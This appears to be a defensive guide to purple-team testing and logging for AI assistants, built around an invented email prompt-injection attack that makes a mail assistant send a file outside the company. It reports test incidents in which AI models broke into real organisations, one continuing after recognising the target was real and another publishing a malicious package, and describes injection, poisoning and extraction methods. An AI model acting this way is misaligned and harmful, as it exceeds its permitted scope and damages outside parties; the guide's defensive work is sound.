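Some attacks on AI leave almost no trace in the logs of a running system. In training-data poisoning, an attacker alters the data a model learns from, perhaps so that it misbehaves only when a certain phrase appears. This may happen months before anyone uses the model. Prompt and output logs might eventually contain the bad answer, but it would look like an ordinary mistake.

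The useful evidence is in earlier records of who added or changed each training file, what the file contained at the time, and which files went into each version of the model. Investigators can then use the model version in the assistant's log to connect a bad answer to a training run. If the company rents its model, only the supplier can have those earlier records.

In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Each question may be harmless by itself, so reading single prompts reveals little. The blue team needs to count each account's questions over weeks and keep enough of the text to see whether someone is working systematically through a subject. Even that can fail if the attacker spreads the questions over hundreds of accounts.

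An attacker could instead steal the model file from a server. Prompt logs would not help detect this, but storage and network logs could show a very large transfer. Detecting the same ATLAS tactic, Exfiltration, can therefore require different records depending on how the attacker carries it out.

### OpenTelemetry's fields for AI

Shared field names save the blue team from having to learn a different set for each supplier. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity, has conventions for generative AI. Their basic unit is the *span*, a record of one operation with its start and end times. Linked spans form a *trace*, which can show every model call and tool call made in handling an employee's request.

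These are the most useful fields for detection, with the requirement levels from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*:

| Field | Content | Level |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Kind of operation, such as `chat`, `retrieval` or `execute_tool` | Required |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The session | Required when available |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | Model that the application asked for | Required if available |
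| `gen_ai.response.model` | Model that answered | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | The tool, and the particular call | Recommended (the call ID if available) |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | What went into the tool and what came back | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Text that the model received and produced | Opt-in |
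| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | The system prompt | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text`, `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | The search, and the documents it found | Opt-in |

Every field that holds the content of a prompt, a document or a tool call is opt-in, meaning it stays empty until someone turns it on. A default installation therefore records that the assistant sent an email but not to whom.

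Even the basic tool records may be missing from a log store that receives model calls. Applications often run tools in their own code, where a ready-made logging library may not record them, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans for them by hand.

The field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has no fields for a guardrail's decision, a document's origin or the human user. It requires only an identifier and a relevance score for a retrieved document. Developers can add their own fields for the missing information, but a detection rule that uses them won't work on another company's system.

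The conventions are also still changing. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August, they still had "Development" status and the new repository had no official release. The old pages mark each field as moved, so a team should take field names from the new repository and record the date it did so.

Earlier changes show how this can break detection. Greptime (2026), a vendor's history of the conventions, reports that version 1.37 replaced separate events for each message with combined fields and renamed `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry's guidance was that existing libraries should keep their old output unless the operator chose the new one. Two parts of the same assistant can therefore record the same fact under different names, and a rule that checks only one name will miss events recorded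 under the other without raising an error.

### The security team's schema

Developers use OpenTelemetry mainly to find faults and slow steps. Blue teams usually work from a central store that also holds events from laptops, firewalls and mail servers. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives security events from different products a common structure, and VentureBeat reports that products from Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike can supply data in that structure.

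OCSF version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added fields for AI. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* describes a new profile (a set of extra fields for existing kinds of event) called `ai_operation`, with two objects, `ai_model` and `message_context`. The profile applies to events about API calls, data stores and processes in lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a third-party copy generated from a development version of 1.9.0.

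lmodel's *Class* page for `message_context` lists a session identifier (`uid`), the `application` that made the request, the `service` that handled it, token counts (a measure of text length) and `ai_role_id`. The role can be a user, assistant, tool, agent, orchestrator or retriever. The object has no field for the prompt's text or a tool's arguments.

That gap matters when a company converts its OpenTelemetry records to OCSF. In OWASP's example event, the tool's name and arguments are stored under `unmapped`, OCSF's container for data without a standard field. The example is labeled version 1.0.0, so it probably predates the AI profile. A careless conversion could drop the recipient's address, even though the assistant recorded it correctly.

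In 2026, OCSF has a numbered release with little detail about AI, while OpenTelemetry has that detail but no release. AWS reports that the maintainers of the two standards have begun to work together. AWS also expected the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, to ratify OCSF as an international standard by June 2026, though ratification by itself would not add any fields.

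For now, a team will probably need both, plus a few fields of its own. The team should test the conversion by comparing one tool call before and after.

### One attack, event by event

The table below shows the records from the first scenario's test on 14 September. The times, identifiers and tool names are invented, but the `gen_ai` fields are real.

| Time | Event | Fields that matter |
|---|---|---|
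| 09:40:12 | Mail server accepts an email | Message M1; outside sender |
| 10:14:02 | Employee asks for a summary of new mail | Employee E5; `gen_ai.conversation.id` = C7 |
| 10:14:03 | Model call | `gen_ai.operation.name` = `chat`; the output requests `read_mail` |
| 10:14:04 | Tool call | `gen_ai.tool.name` = `read_mail`; `gen_ai.tool.call.result` contains M1 |
| 10:14:06 | Model call | The output requests `search_files` |
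| 10:14:07 | Tool call | `gen_ai.tool.name` = `search_files`; the result contains dummy file F3 |
| 10:14:09 | Model call | The output requests `send_mail` |
| 10:14:10 | Tool call | `gen_ai.tool.name` = `send_mail`; `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` contains the outside address and F3 |
| 10:14:11 | Mail server sends an email | Message M2; sender E5; outside recipient |
| 10:14:13 | Model call | The output is the employee's summary |

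The draft rule needs facts from several of these records. M1's entry on the mail server shows that the email came from outside. The session identifier C7 connects the tool calls. The attachment and the recipient come from `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`.

If the company had left that field off, which is the default, the log would show `read_mail`, `search_files` and `send_mail` within six seconds. An employee who asks the assistant to read a colleague's request, find the file and send it to her produces the same three records in the same order. The assistant's log would record the theft, but no rule could distinguish it from the employee's request.

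The mail server's log still has the outside address, but it lists the employee as the sender, and staff send attachments to customers all day. The blue team could use that entry only if the two logs shared an identifier, for example if the assistant also recorded the number M2. Jardine's developers had a smaller version of this problem when a search for error responses returned a request number but no user. They solved it with a short script that looked up the user in a second query.

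Other missing fields would do less damage. Without the session identifier, the team could still match events by employee and time, but would make some mistakes. Without the email's origin, the rule would have to treat all mail as outside mail and would raise more false alarms.

An employee may really have asked the assistant to send that file to a customer. Only the employee's own words, in `gen_ai.input.messages`, would show whether they did, which is a good reason to keep at least some prompt text.

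### Volume and private content

Keeping all the prompt text takes a lot of storage because an application typically resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. In the sequence above, full logging would store the outsider's email four times, once as the result of `read_mail` and once in the input of each of the three later model calls.

If each record contains the full input to a model call, earlier messages are stored repeatedly. When each step adds the same amount of text, a task with *n* calls stores *n*(*n* + 1)/2 times that amount. Four calls store 10 times the amount and forty calls store 820 times, so ten times as many calls take 82 times the space. Storing each message once and pointing to it from later records avoids most of this duplication.

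The text is also private. A full log of the mail assistant's prompts is a second copy of much of the company's mail, open to everyone who can search the logs. In the second scenario, where the assistant looks for passwords, full logging would copy those passwords into the log store, giving an attacker another place to steal them.

Recorded attacks can still be dangerous. AWS promotes OCSF partly for use by AI agents that read logs and investigate alerts. Such an agent would read the outsider's email in the logs, including the instructions in it, so it would also need protection against prompt injection.

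OpenTelemetry records no content by default. Developers can choose to put the content on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for test environments, or store it separately and put only a reference on the span. For live systems with sensitive data or high volume, OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage, which can have stricter access rules than the rest of the log. Its documentation does not yet define a common format for the reference, so each company has to choose one.

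How long to keep the records depends on the attack. An email injection is over in seconds, but a planted document may sit in the file store for months before the assistant retrieves it. If the company deletes all records after 30 days, nobody will be able to trace how the document got there. It makes sense to keep the small fields (time, session, tool, recipient and document identifier) much longer than the text.

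### What redaction, sampling and hashing lose

Redaction replaces names, addresses, passwords and similar details with placeholders before storage. It reduces the harm from a stolen log, but a redaction tool that masks every email address also removes the recipient that the draft rule needs. The company can avoid this by labelling each recipient "inside" or "outside" before masking the address. Redaction can also damage the injected text, which makes it harder to work out how the attack succeeded.

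Sampling keeps only a fraction of the traces. This works for measuring speed, because slow steps tend to recur, but an attack may happen only once. If a system keeps a random share *p* of its traces, the chance of recording at least one of *n* attacks is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a 1% sampling rate, a single attack has a 99% chance of going unrecorded, and it would take 69 attacks for the chance of recording at least one to reach 50%.

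Sampling by event type is better. OpenTelemetry recommends setting `gen_ai.operation.name` when a span begins so that a sampler can use it. The mail assistant could keep every `execute_tool` span and only some of the `chat` spans. The draft rule would still work, but the prompt behind an alert might be missing when an investigator looks for it.

A hash is a short code computed from a text, and identical texts always give the same code. If the company stores a hash of each incoming email rather than its text, it can see that the same message reached forty employees. But changing one character produces a completely different hash, so an attacker who varies the wording slightly will defeat the comparison. Nobody can recover the injected instruction from the email's hash either.

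Hashing also does little to protect short or predictable values. Anyone with a list of customers' addresses can hash each one and look for matches in the log. Adding a key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

For the mail assistant, a reasonable compromise is to record everything about each tool call except the text of emails and files, and to keep that text in restricted storage for a shorter period. Hashes can then link repeated messages after the company has deleted the text. The log still contains private information, since even a list of who received which file can be sensitive.

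### When a provider runs the model

Many companies send their prompts to a model on a provider's servers. They can still record much of what happens because their own application sends the prompt, receives the answer and, in many designs, runs the tools. The provider's internal filters and its changes to the model are harder to see. Comparing `gen_ai.request.model` with `gen_ai.response.model` can show which dated version answered when the application requested a general name, but it can't reveal a change the provider makes without changing the name.

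If the provider also runs the agent and its tools, the company can record much less itself and depends on what the provider exports, though business products may export quite a lot. Elastic, which sells log-search software, says enterprise customers can use OpenAI's Compliance Logs Platform to get records of logins, changes to roles and policies, conversations, requests to connected apps, and tool calls by the coding agent Codex. The blue team should find out how quickly events arrive before relying on such an export, because a complete record that arrives a day late can help the team investigate a theft but not stop it.

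The easiest way to check the logging is to rehearse without an attack. A tester asks the mail assistant to read a harmless email, find a dummy file and send it to a test mailbox outside the company. The blue team then looks in its own log store for each field that the draft rule needs. If a field is missing, the developers can add it before the exercise, or the teams can record the gap in the mapping's telemetry line.

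## Running the attacks with both teams present

Once the blue team can find every field that the draft rule needs, the attacks can start. The exercise has eight steps:

1. Agree on the scope of the test and on what will stop it.
2. Assign roles.
3. Write down what each attack should trigger.
4. Run the attack.
5. Inspect the logs together.
6. Record the outcome.
7. Fix what failed.
8. Run the same attack again.

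The middle of this list resembles the procedure in SCYTHE's *Empowering Cybersecurity Collaboration through PTEF*. A coordinator presents the attack, and everyone discusses what the security controls should do. The red team then shares its screen while it attacks. The blue team follows its normal detection and response process and shares its screen to confirm what it found.

SCYTHE designed these steps for ordinary networks. The same attack on a language model can produce a different result each time, so step 4 needs many runs. An agent can also act on systems that nobody meant to include, which makes step 1 more important.

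### Scope and stop conditions

The scope should list everything the agent may access. In the invented exercise, the mail assistant gets a test account, a separate file store of dummy files, and permission to send mail to one outside mailbox, which the red team owns. The file store is separate because a hijacked assistant may pick the wrong file, and a test on the real store could send out a real contract.

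The test copy should run the same model version, guardrail and settings as the assistant staff use, and send its logs to the same place. Otherwise the teams will be measuring the defences of a different system.

Anyone in the exercise can stop it, and must do so if:

- the test account sends mail to any address other than the red team's mailbox;
- a real document appears in the assistant's search results;
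- the assistant or an attack tool connects to a system outside the scope;
- the blue team finds signs of a real attack.

The teams also need a way to stop the assistant, and should test it beforehand. Closing the chat window may not be enough, because the assistant can keep working in the background. Revoking its access to mail and files is safer.

### Tests that reached real companies

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during security tests. Those tests measured how well a model can attack, whereas the mail assistant is the target, but the same mistakes could happen in any test of an agent with tools.

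Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In six of the runs, Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the connection open.

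In four of the six runs, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, so it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it continued. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it before PyPI removed it about an hour later. An unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

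Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the name clash to a human oversight. It says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A short trial run would almost certainly have missed them.

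The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* quotes security experts who found Irregular's account evasive. The account gives no total number of incidents, and Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, noted that it names nobody responsible for the fixes. He also pointed out that one proposed fix, checking invented names again before each run, would help only if the real website had appeared after Irregular designed the test.

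These cases suggest several isolation checks:

- *Test the connection.* Before each session, someone should try to reach the internet from the machine where the agent runs. Neither a configuration file nor a sentence in the prompt proves that the connection is closed.
- *Check invented names.* The team should look up every company, website and software package in the scenario, both when it writes the test and on the day. Web addresses ending in `.test` or `.invalid` are safer still, because nobody can register them.
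- *Count package registries as internet access.* An agent that can publish software can affect anyone who installs it.
- *Watch the network from outside the test machine.* Irregular found its logs hard to monitor because they are full of attacks by design, and ordinary tools flag most of them. A list of permitted addresses avoids this problem. The monitor doesn't have to decide whether an attack is legitimate, only whether its destination is on the list, and it can cut the connection if not.
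- *State the scope in the prompt.* Anthropic thinks that this alone would probably have kept Claude off the internet. It costs almost nothing, but it is only an instruction, so the network must be closed as well.
- *Agree who checks.* If one company supplies the environment and another supplies the agent, a named person should confirm in writing that the isolation works.

Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic. The mail assistant's test must allow outgoing email, since the attack ends by sending one. The company's mail server can do this by delivering the test account's mail only to the red team's mailbox and holding everything else.

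### Roles and predictions

SCYTHE (2021) lists the participants in a purple-team exercise as sponsors, a coordinator, threat-intelligence staff, a red team and three kinds of defender: those who watch alerts, those who search for hidden attackers and those who investigate incidents. SCYTHE adds that not every exercise needs all of them, and that a company can use an outside firm for some. An exercise on an AI assistant also needs the people who built it.

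| Role | Job in the mail assistant's exercise (invented) |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | Approves the scope and the staff time |
| Coordinator | Finishes the planning, runs the schedule and keeps the list of runs |
| Red team | Sends the emails and watches the outside mailbox |
| Tester | Plays the employee and asks for a summary |
| Blue team | Watches for alerts and searches the logs |
| Assistant's developer | Explains the guardrail and the logs, and adds missing fields |
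| Mail and file-store administrators | Supply the records that the assistant does not write |

One person can fill several roles, but the person who sends an attack shouldn't also be the one who looks for it.

Before each attack, everyone writes down what it should trigger. For the first email, the blue team might predict that the guardrail will let the text through, that the log will show three tool calls and that an alert will follow within a minute. Without a written prediction, people who see the log entry afterwards can easily convince themselves they would have found it.

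Predictions are also useful when an attack fails. If the blue team expected an alert but the guardrail blocked the email first, the detection rule is still untested. The red team can test it by starting at a later step in the attack chain.

### Running an attack and reading the logs

Every run should start in a new session with the earlier test emails deleted. If they are still in the mailbox, a request to summarise new mail may retrieve two attacks at once. The coordinator gives each run a number and records its start time. The number must not appear in the email, because the guardrail or a detection rule could respond to it.

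The blue team then searches the logs without help. After it reports what it found, the red team gives the exact time and session identifier, and the two teams search again together. This order partly avoids the problem of the blue team knowing where to look. If the blue team finds the theft only with the red team's help, the teams should still record it as "logged" in the mapping, but they should also note how it was found.

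The teams need to agree in advance on what makes a log usable. For the mail assistant, a usable log could be one that lets the blue team work out which email the assistant read, which file it sent and who received the file. An entry that records only that `send_mail` ran would not count.

When something fails, the teams should change one thing and then repeat the attack. If they add a log field, rewrite a rule and replace the guardrail before repeating it, they will not know which change caused any improvement.

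### Single techniques and whole chains

A test of one technique is easy to repeat, and a failure is easy to locate. A scenario that chains several techniques also tests whether the blue team connects the events, but it yields less information about the later steps because many runs never reach them. If an injection works in 30% of runs and every successful injection leads to a theft, the teams need about 67 runs to see 20 thefts.

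Attack chains can also pass through parts of the system outside the chat window, which a tool that only types messages there will miss. *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes a test by Google's security firm Mandiant of a banking chatbot that was not yet in use. The red team found an exposed interface that let it control the database server. It also found that the user's browser sent the whole chat history back to the bank in a form that anyone could edit. The team inserted fake system messages into the history, and the model accepted them, which let the team make unauthorised changes to accounts.

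This is a single case, and Mandiant sells such tests, but it supports testing the whole application as well as the model. A sensible plan is to test each technique many times to find the weak points, then run fewer complete chains to see how the blue team interprets them.

### Announced and unannounced exercises

The ECB puts its purple exercise after a secret attack. A post from SANS, a security training organisation, instead recommends that anyone building a new internal red team start with an open exercise, to establish basic detection and get the teams working together, and run a stealth test later.

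They probably differ because they were written for different organisations. The ECB's rules apply to large financial firms with experienced defenders, who can learn from a surprise attack. Few blue teams have investigated a hijacked AI assistant. A secret test would probably show that they missed the attack, which they could have predicted, so it makes sense to begin with an open one.

Advance notice affects people much more than software. A detection rule works the same way whether or not anyone expects the attack, provided that nobody adjusts it for the exercise. The results for logs and alerts from an open exercise are therefore fairly trustworthy. But if four analysts are waiting for an alert, their reaction is weak evidence of what would happen at three in the morning.

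A partial surprise can test this. The head of the blue team knows about the exercise, but the analysts on duty know only that an attack will come sometime that month. The head can then stop an analyst from shutting down the mail server or calling the police.

### What the attack tools contribute

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, builds attacks from reusable parts. One part supplies a prompt, others may translate or encode it, and a scorer evaluates the target's reply. More complex attacks use another model to revise the prompt over several turns. PyRIT's 1.0.0 release renamed core concepts and dropped compatibility with earlier versions, according to *PyRIT*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, so teams with older scripts will probably have to rewrite some of them. Microsoft has also built PyRIT into its AI Red Teaming Agent, a service that tests both models and agents and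 was in public preview in 2025 (Microsoft, 2025).

PyRIT records the outcome of each attack as success, failure, undetermined or error. The teams should repeat any run that ends in an error, such as a timeout, because they learn nothing about the target from it. A person needs to read the conversation when the outcome is undetermined.

NVIDIA's garak works more like a scanner. It sends a library of prepared attacks, called probes, and examines the replies with detectors. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* gives a default of ten replies per prompt. The word "detector" can cause confusion in a purple-team exercise, because a garak detector checks whether the model misbehaved, while a detection rule checks whether the company would notice. A garak "hit" means that an attack succeeded, and the blue team may have missed it.

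In October 2026, NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak* covered a pre-release of version 0.17.2. That version calculates confidence intervals by default and can group results by a published taxonomy, such as OWASP's. The reference's example taxonomies do not include ATLAS, so a team may have to add the ATLAS identifiers itself. The team also needs garak's full report to calculate a success rate, because the separate hit log contains only successful attacks.

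Promptfoo tests language model applications using a settings file. It is now part of OpenAI but remains open source, and the team has promised to keep supporting other companies' models. According to Promptfoo's documentation, the `mitre:atlas` setting accepts all 16 ATLAS tactics and has checks for all of them except AI Model Access.

That coverage is less complete than it sounds, because the checks are organized by tactic and each tactic contains many techniques. Some checks also match their tactics only loosely. In ATLAS, Resource Development means gathering what an attacker needs for an attack, but promptfoo's checks for it test whether the model will help with cybercrime, illegal drugs or weapons. Promptfoo's check for indirect prompt injection appears under Initial Access, AI Attack Staging and Exfiltration, so one weakness can show up as three failures. The teams should enter each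 promptfoo result in the mapping under the technique that the check actually tests.

MITRE is preparing complete attack scenarios, which it calls emulation playbooks. Cunningham and Dotter reported in May 2026 that the first ones cover prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The playbooks use Ansible, a tool that sets up computer systems from written instructions, so that a team can swap in different models. At that time, MITRE was planning to publish the code and to add plugins for Caldera, its platform for automating attacks on ordinary networks. If those plugins appear, a team could run both the assistant hijacking and the later break-in from one program.

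*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) lists weaknesses that earlier reviews found in these tools: garak relies heavily on fixed sets of attacks and has a high margin of error, and PyRIT lacks formal reporting. Some of this is probably out of date, since NVIDIA now describes garak as having adaptive probes as well as fixed ones. The researchers also have a rival tool to promote.

Their own tool uses a language model to judge whether each attack worked, which is another source of error. The judge was right 92% of the time. At that rate, about 16 of 200 results would be wrong. The mail assistant's exercise does not need such a judge, because the teams can check whether the dummy file arrived in the outside mailbox.

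The output of these tools goes in the mapping's "test" line and in the part of the "result" line that records whether the attack worked. The blue team has to add what the company logged and whether an alert fired. The red team needs to save the time and session identifier of every attempt so that the teams can match attempts to logs and alerts. The red team also needs to write a short script for the mail attack, which has to arrive as an email and wait for someone to request a summary.

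### Why one run is not enough

Lempinen and colleagues argue that a single test of a system with variable outputs is often arbitrary. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) similarly warns that an attack success rate is specific to one session and may not recur. It recommends a series of runs, with attacks that suit the application's subject.

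If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* runs fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. An attack with a 30% success rate fails on a single run 70% of the time. It fails five times in a row 17% of the time, and 25 times in a row about 1 time in 7,500.

Rare successes are harder to rule out. An attack that works 5% of the time still has a 28% chance of failing in all 25 runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, zero successes in 25 runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as 11%. Bringing that limit below 1% would take 299 runs without a success.

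Even a 1% success rate can matter, because sending email costs the attacker almost nothing. If an outsider sends the message to 1,000 employees and all of them ask for a summary, the attack would steal ten files on average.

### Two hundred attempts on the mail assistant

In the invented exercise, the red team prepares eight implementations of the mail attack. The instructions appear as:

- plain text in the body of the email;
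- text that formatting hides from the reader;
- part of a quoted earlier message;
- text in an attached document;
- text in an attached image;
- text in another language;
- encoded text;
- fragments spread over two emails.

The teams run each implementation 25 times, for 200 attempts in all. The blue team has switched on a first draft of its rule.

| Outcome | Attempts | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
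| The guardrail blocked the attack | 90 | 45% |
| The model did not follow the instruction | 50 | 25% |
| The attack succeeded and raised an alert | 24 | 12% |
| The attack succeeded and left a log, but no alert | 27 | 13.5% |
| The attack succeeded and left no usable log | 9 | 4.5% |

The attack succeeded in 60 of 200 attempts (30%). The blue team's rule detected 24 of those 60 (40%). Even a perfect rule could have caught only 51 of the 60 (85%), because the other nine left nothing usable to search.

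Sixty successes are a small sample, so the 40% needs a margin of error. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for proportions. For an observed share *p* in *n* cases, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

At the 95% level, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.4 and *n* = 60, the interval runs from about 29% to 53%.

That is too narrow because the formula treats the 60 successes as independent, when runs of the same implementation resemble each other. If the assistant tends to paste a file's text into its message instead of attaching it, a rule that looks for attachments will miss nearly every run of that kind, and each miss after the first few adds little information.

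A common correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of cases in a group and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Here *m* is 60/8, or 7.5. If *ρ* were 0.3, which is only a guess, the 60 successes would count as about 20 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 22% to 61%. If every run of an implementation turned out the same way, *ρ* would be 1 and the 60 successes would count as eight.

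The mapping should therefore report each implementation's result as well as the total. In the next exercise, the red team could learn more about detection by running 20 implementations 10 times each than by running 8 implementations 25 times each, though with fewer runs of each, it would be more likely to miss an attack that rarely works. The interval applies only to these eight implementations and others very like them, because no formula can correct for attacks the red team did not think of.

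### Why the 50 refusals don't count as a control

Adding the 50 attempts that the model ignored to the 90 that the guardrail blocked would give the misleading impression that the company's defences stopped 70% of attacks. Some software can lead to the same mistake. DefectDojo, a program for managing security findings, treats a PyRIT "failure" as a sign that the guardrails worked and does not import it.

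But no guardrail acted in those 50 attempts. The email reached the model, which happened not to follow the instruction in it. In the 110 attempts that got past the guardrail, the model followed the instruction 60 times, or 55%. A new model version or a small change of wording could raise that rate, and no setting would have changed to warn the blue team.

Training a model to resist injected instructions is a security control because it prevents attacks, but a single failed attack does not show that the training stopped it. The model might have overlooked the instruction in a long email or taken a different path by chance. To credit the training, the teams would have to run the same emails against versions of the model with and without that training and compare how often each follows the instructions. Few companies that rent a model can do this, so the accurate entry is "not followed", together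 with the model version.

The guardrail blocked 90 emails, but some of them would have failed anyway. If the model had followed them at the same 55% rate, the guardrail would have prevented about 49 thefts. The blocked emails may well have differed from the others, perhaps by being more obvious. To check, the teams could repeat them in the test copy with the guardrail off.

The developers add the log fields needed to detect the nine invisible thefts, the blue team works out why its rule missed the 27 it could have caught, and someone checks how the analysts handled the 24 alerts. After each fix, the teams repeat all 200 attempts, including the ones that failed, because a change that helps detect one attack can make another harder to detect.

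## Writing and testing the detection rules

In the invented exercise, the blue team's first rule missed 27 thefts that the logs had recorded in usable detail. The team now has to rewrite the rule and can choose from several kinds that check different parts of an attack.

Every rule needs a data source, a condition and a time window. It should also have tags linking it to ATLAS or ATT&CK, and a list of known false positives (harmless activities that trigger it). With that list, an analyst who gets an alert can check the most likely harmless explanation first.

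### The main kinds of rule

| Kind | What it can see | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Text pattern:* a search for known wording | Attacks that reuse published phrases | New wording, other languages, text inside images | Cheap to run, but someone must keep adding patterns |
| *Classifier:* a model that judges whether text is an attack | Reworded versions of familiar attacks | Unfamiliar attacks, and text written to fool it | Slower, and needs a new test after every update |
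| *Count of guardrail events* | Someone who keeps trying and keeps getting caught | Everything the guardrail let through | Almost nothing if a guardrail is already running |
| *Sequence of tool or process behaviour* | A harmful combination of actions, however the attacker worded the request | Attacks that take another route or outlast the time window | Complete logs with shared identifiers |
| *Change to settings* | Someone switching off or rewriting a defence | Attacks that leave the settings alone | Few alerts, but each needs checking against planned work |

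A sequence rule is harder to evade than a text pattern, because an attacker can reword an email endlessly but still has to get the file out of the mail assistant to steal it. However, a sequence rule fires later. In the test on 14 September, the outsider's email arrived 34 minutes before the file left, so a text pattern running on incoming mail could have raised an alert in time to prevent the theft. A sequence rule could not have fired until the assistant sent the file.

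Classifiers take longer to run than patterns, but the extra time may be manageable. Agent Threat Rules, an open-source project that publishes detection rules for AI agents, estimates under 5 milliseconds for a pattern match and about 500 milliseconds for a language model's judgement. At 100,000 sessions a day, one judgement per session would take about 14 hours of model time, which a company can spread over several machines. The harder problem is that a language model acting as judge has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to inject instructions into the judge as well.

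A company can reduce the cost and the exposure by using the model later in the process. The detection.fyi catalogue of public detection rules includes some that have a language model review several existing alerts about the same machine or user and return a verdict with a confidence score. The model reads only what other rules have flagged, so it can't find an attack that all of them missed.

### Three published rules, field by field

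The log-search company Elastic publishes its rules with their full queries, so anyone can compare what a rule does with what its title promises. Three of them cover guardrail counts, process behaviour and settings:

- Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* (2024) is for companies that rent models through Bedrock, an Amazon service.
- Elastic's *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* (2025) is for computers that run AI programs such as coding assistants.
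- Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* (2026) covers changes to Bedrock's filters.

| Field | Repeated violations | Encoding, then connecting | Guardrail deleted or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Log of calls to Bedrock models | Process and network events from the computer | CloudTrail, which logs administrative requests in an Amazon cloud account |
| Condition | More than one violation by the same user, with the same model and account | An AI program starts a process that encodes or compresses data, and this process then tries to reach a public address | Any of four requests that delete or change a guardrail succeeds |
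| Time window | The last 60 minutes, checked every 10 | At most 30 seconds between the two events; the last 9 minutes, checked every 5 | The last 6 minutes, checked every 5 |
| ATLAS tags | T0051, T0054 | T0086 | None |
| ATT&CK tags | None | T1027, T1560, T1030 | T1562.001 |
| Known false positives | Users who misunderstand the policy; policies that are too strict | Ordinary work that encodes data before sending it; developers uploading training data | Engineers tuning or retiring guardrails |

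All three have medium severity and a risk score of 47, so the scores won't help an analyst decide which alert to open first.

### What the guardrail count depends on

The first rule counts only events that the guardrail has flagged. In the 200 attempts against the mail assistant, the guardrail blocked 90 emails and let 110 through. All 60 thefts came from those 110, so the rule would have counted none of the thefts. It could still expose an attacker who fails several times before succeeding, a common pattern in direct attacks on chatbots.

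A rule that requires two violations by the same user works less well for indirect injection, because the user in the log is the employee who asked for a summary. An outsider who sends one email each to 1,000 employees might cause 1,000 violations without triggering the rule, because each employee would have only one. Counting violations by email sender would fix this, if the log includes the sender.

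A violation is also not always an attack. Bedrock's guardrails enforce policies on topics, words and sensitive information, so an employee can trigger an alert by using a banned word twice. That alert can carry the ATLAS tags for prompt injection (T0051) and jailbreaking (T0054), which means getting a model to drop its safety restrictions.

The query contains no session identifier, so the "session" in the title means whatever one user did in the past hour. Each check covers an hour and runs every ten minutes, so the same two violations can match six times in a row. A team should find out whether its software merges the repeated matches.

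Elastic's companion rule, *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User*, covers part of the blind spot by looking for more than five calls that bypass the guardrail. Its description refers to calls within one minute, but the version 4 query works out the minute of each call and then counts by user alone. Six calls spread over an hour would therefore also trigger it, and developers testing a new model could easily make that many. Neither rule helps with an email that the guardrail checked and wrongly passed.

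### Following a sequence of actions

The encoding rule covers a fixed list of AI programs, including Claude, Cursor, Copilot and Ollama, as well as scripts whose command line mentions a common AI library. It fires when one of them starts a process that encodes or compresses data and a connection to a public address follows within 30 seconds. Attackers often compress or encode stolen data before sending it, so this sequence can suggest theft even if each event is harmless on its own.

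The query also requires both events to belong to the same process. Utilities such as gzip and tar are on the rule's list of encoding tools, but they normally compress files without connecting to anything. If an agent compresses a file with gzip and another program uploads it, the two events occur in the right order but have different process identifiers, so the rule doesn't fire. It should fire when one script both compresses and uploads the file. A purple team could confirm this in a few minutes, but someone who read only the rule's description would probably assume that it covers both cases.

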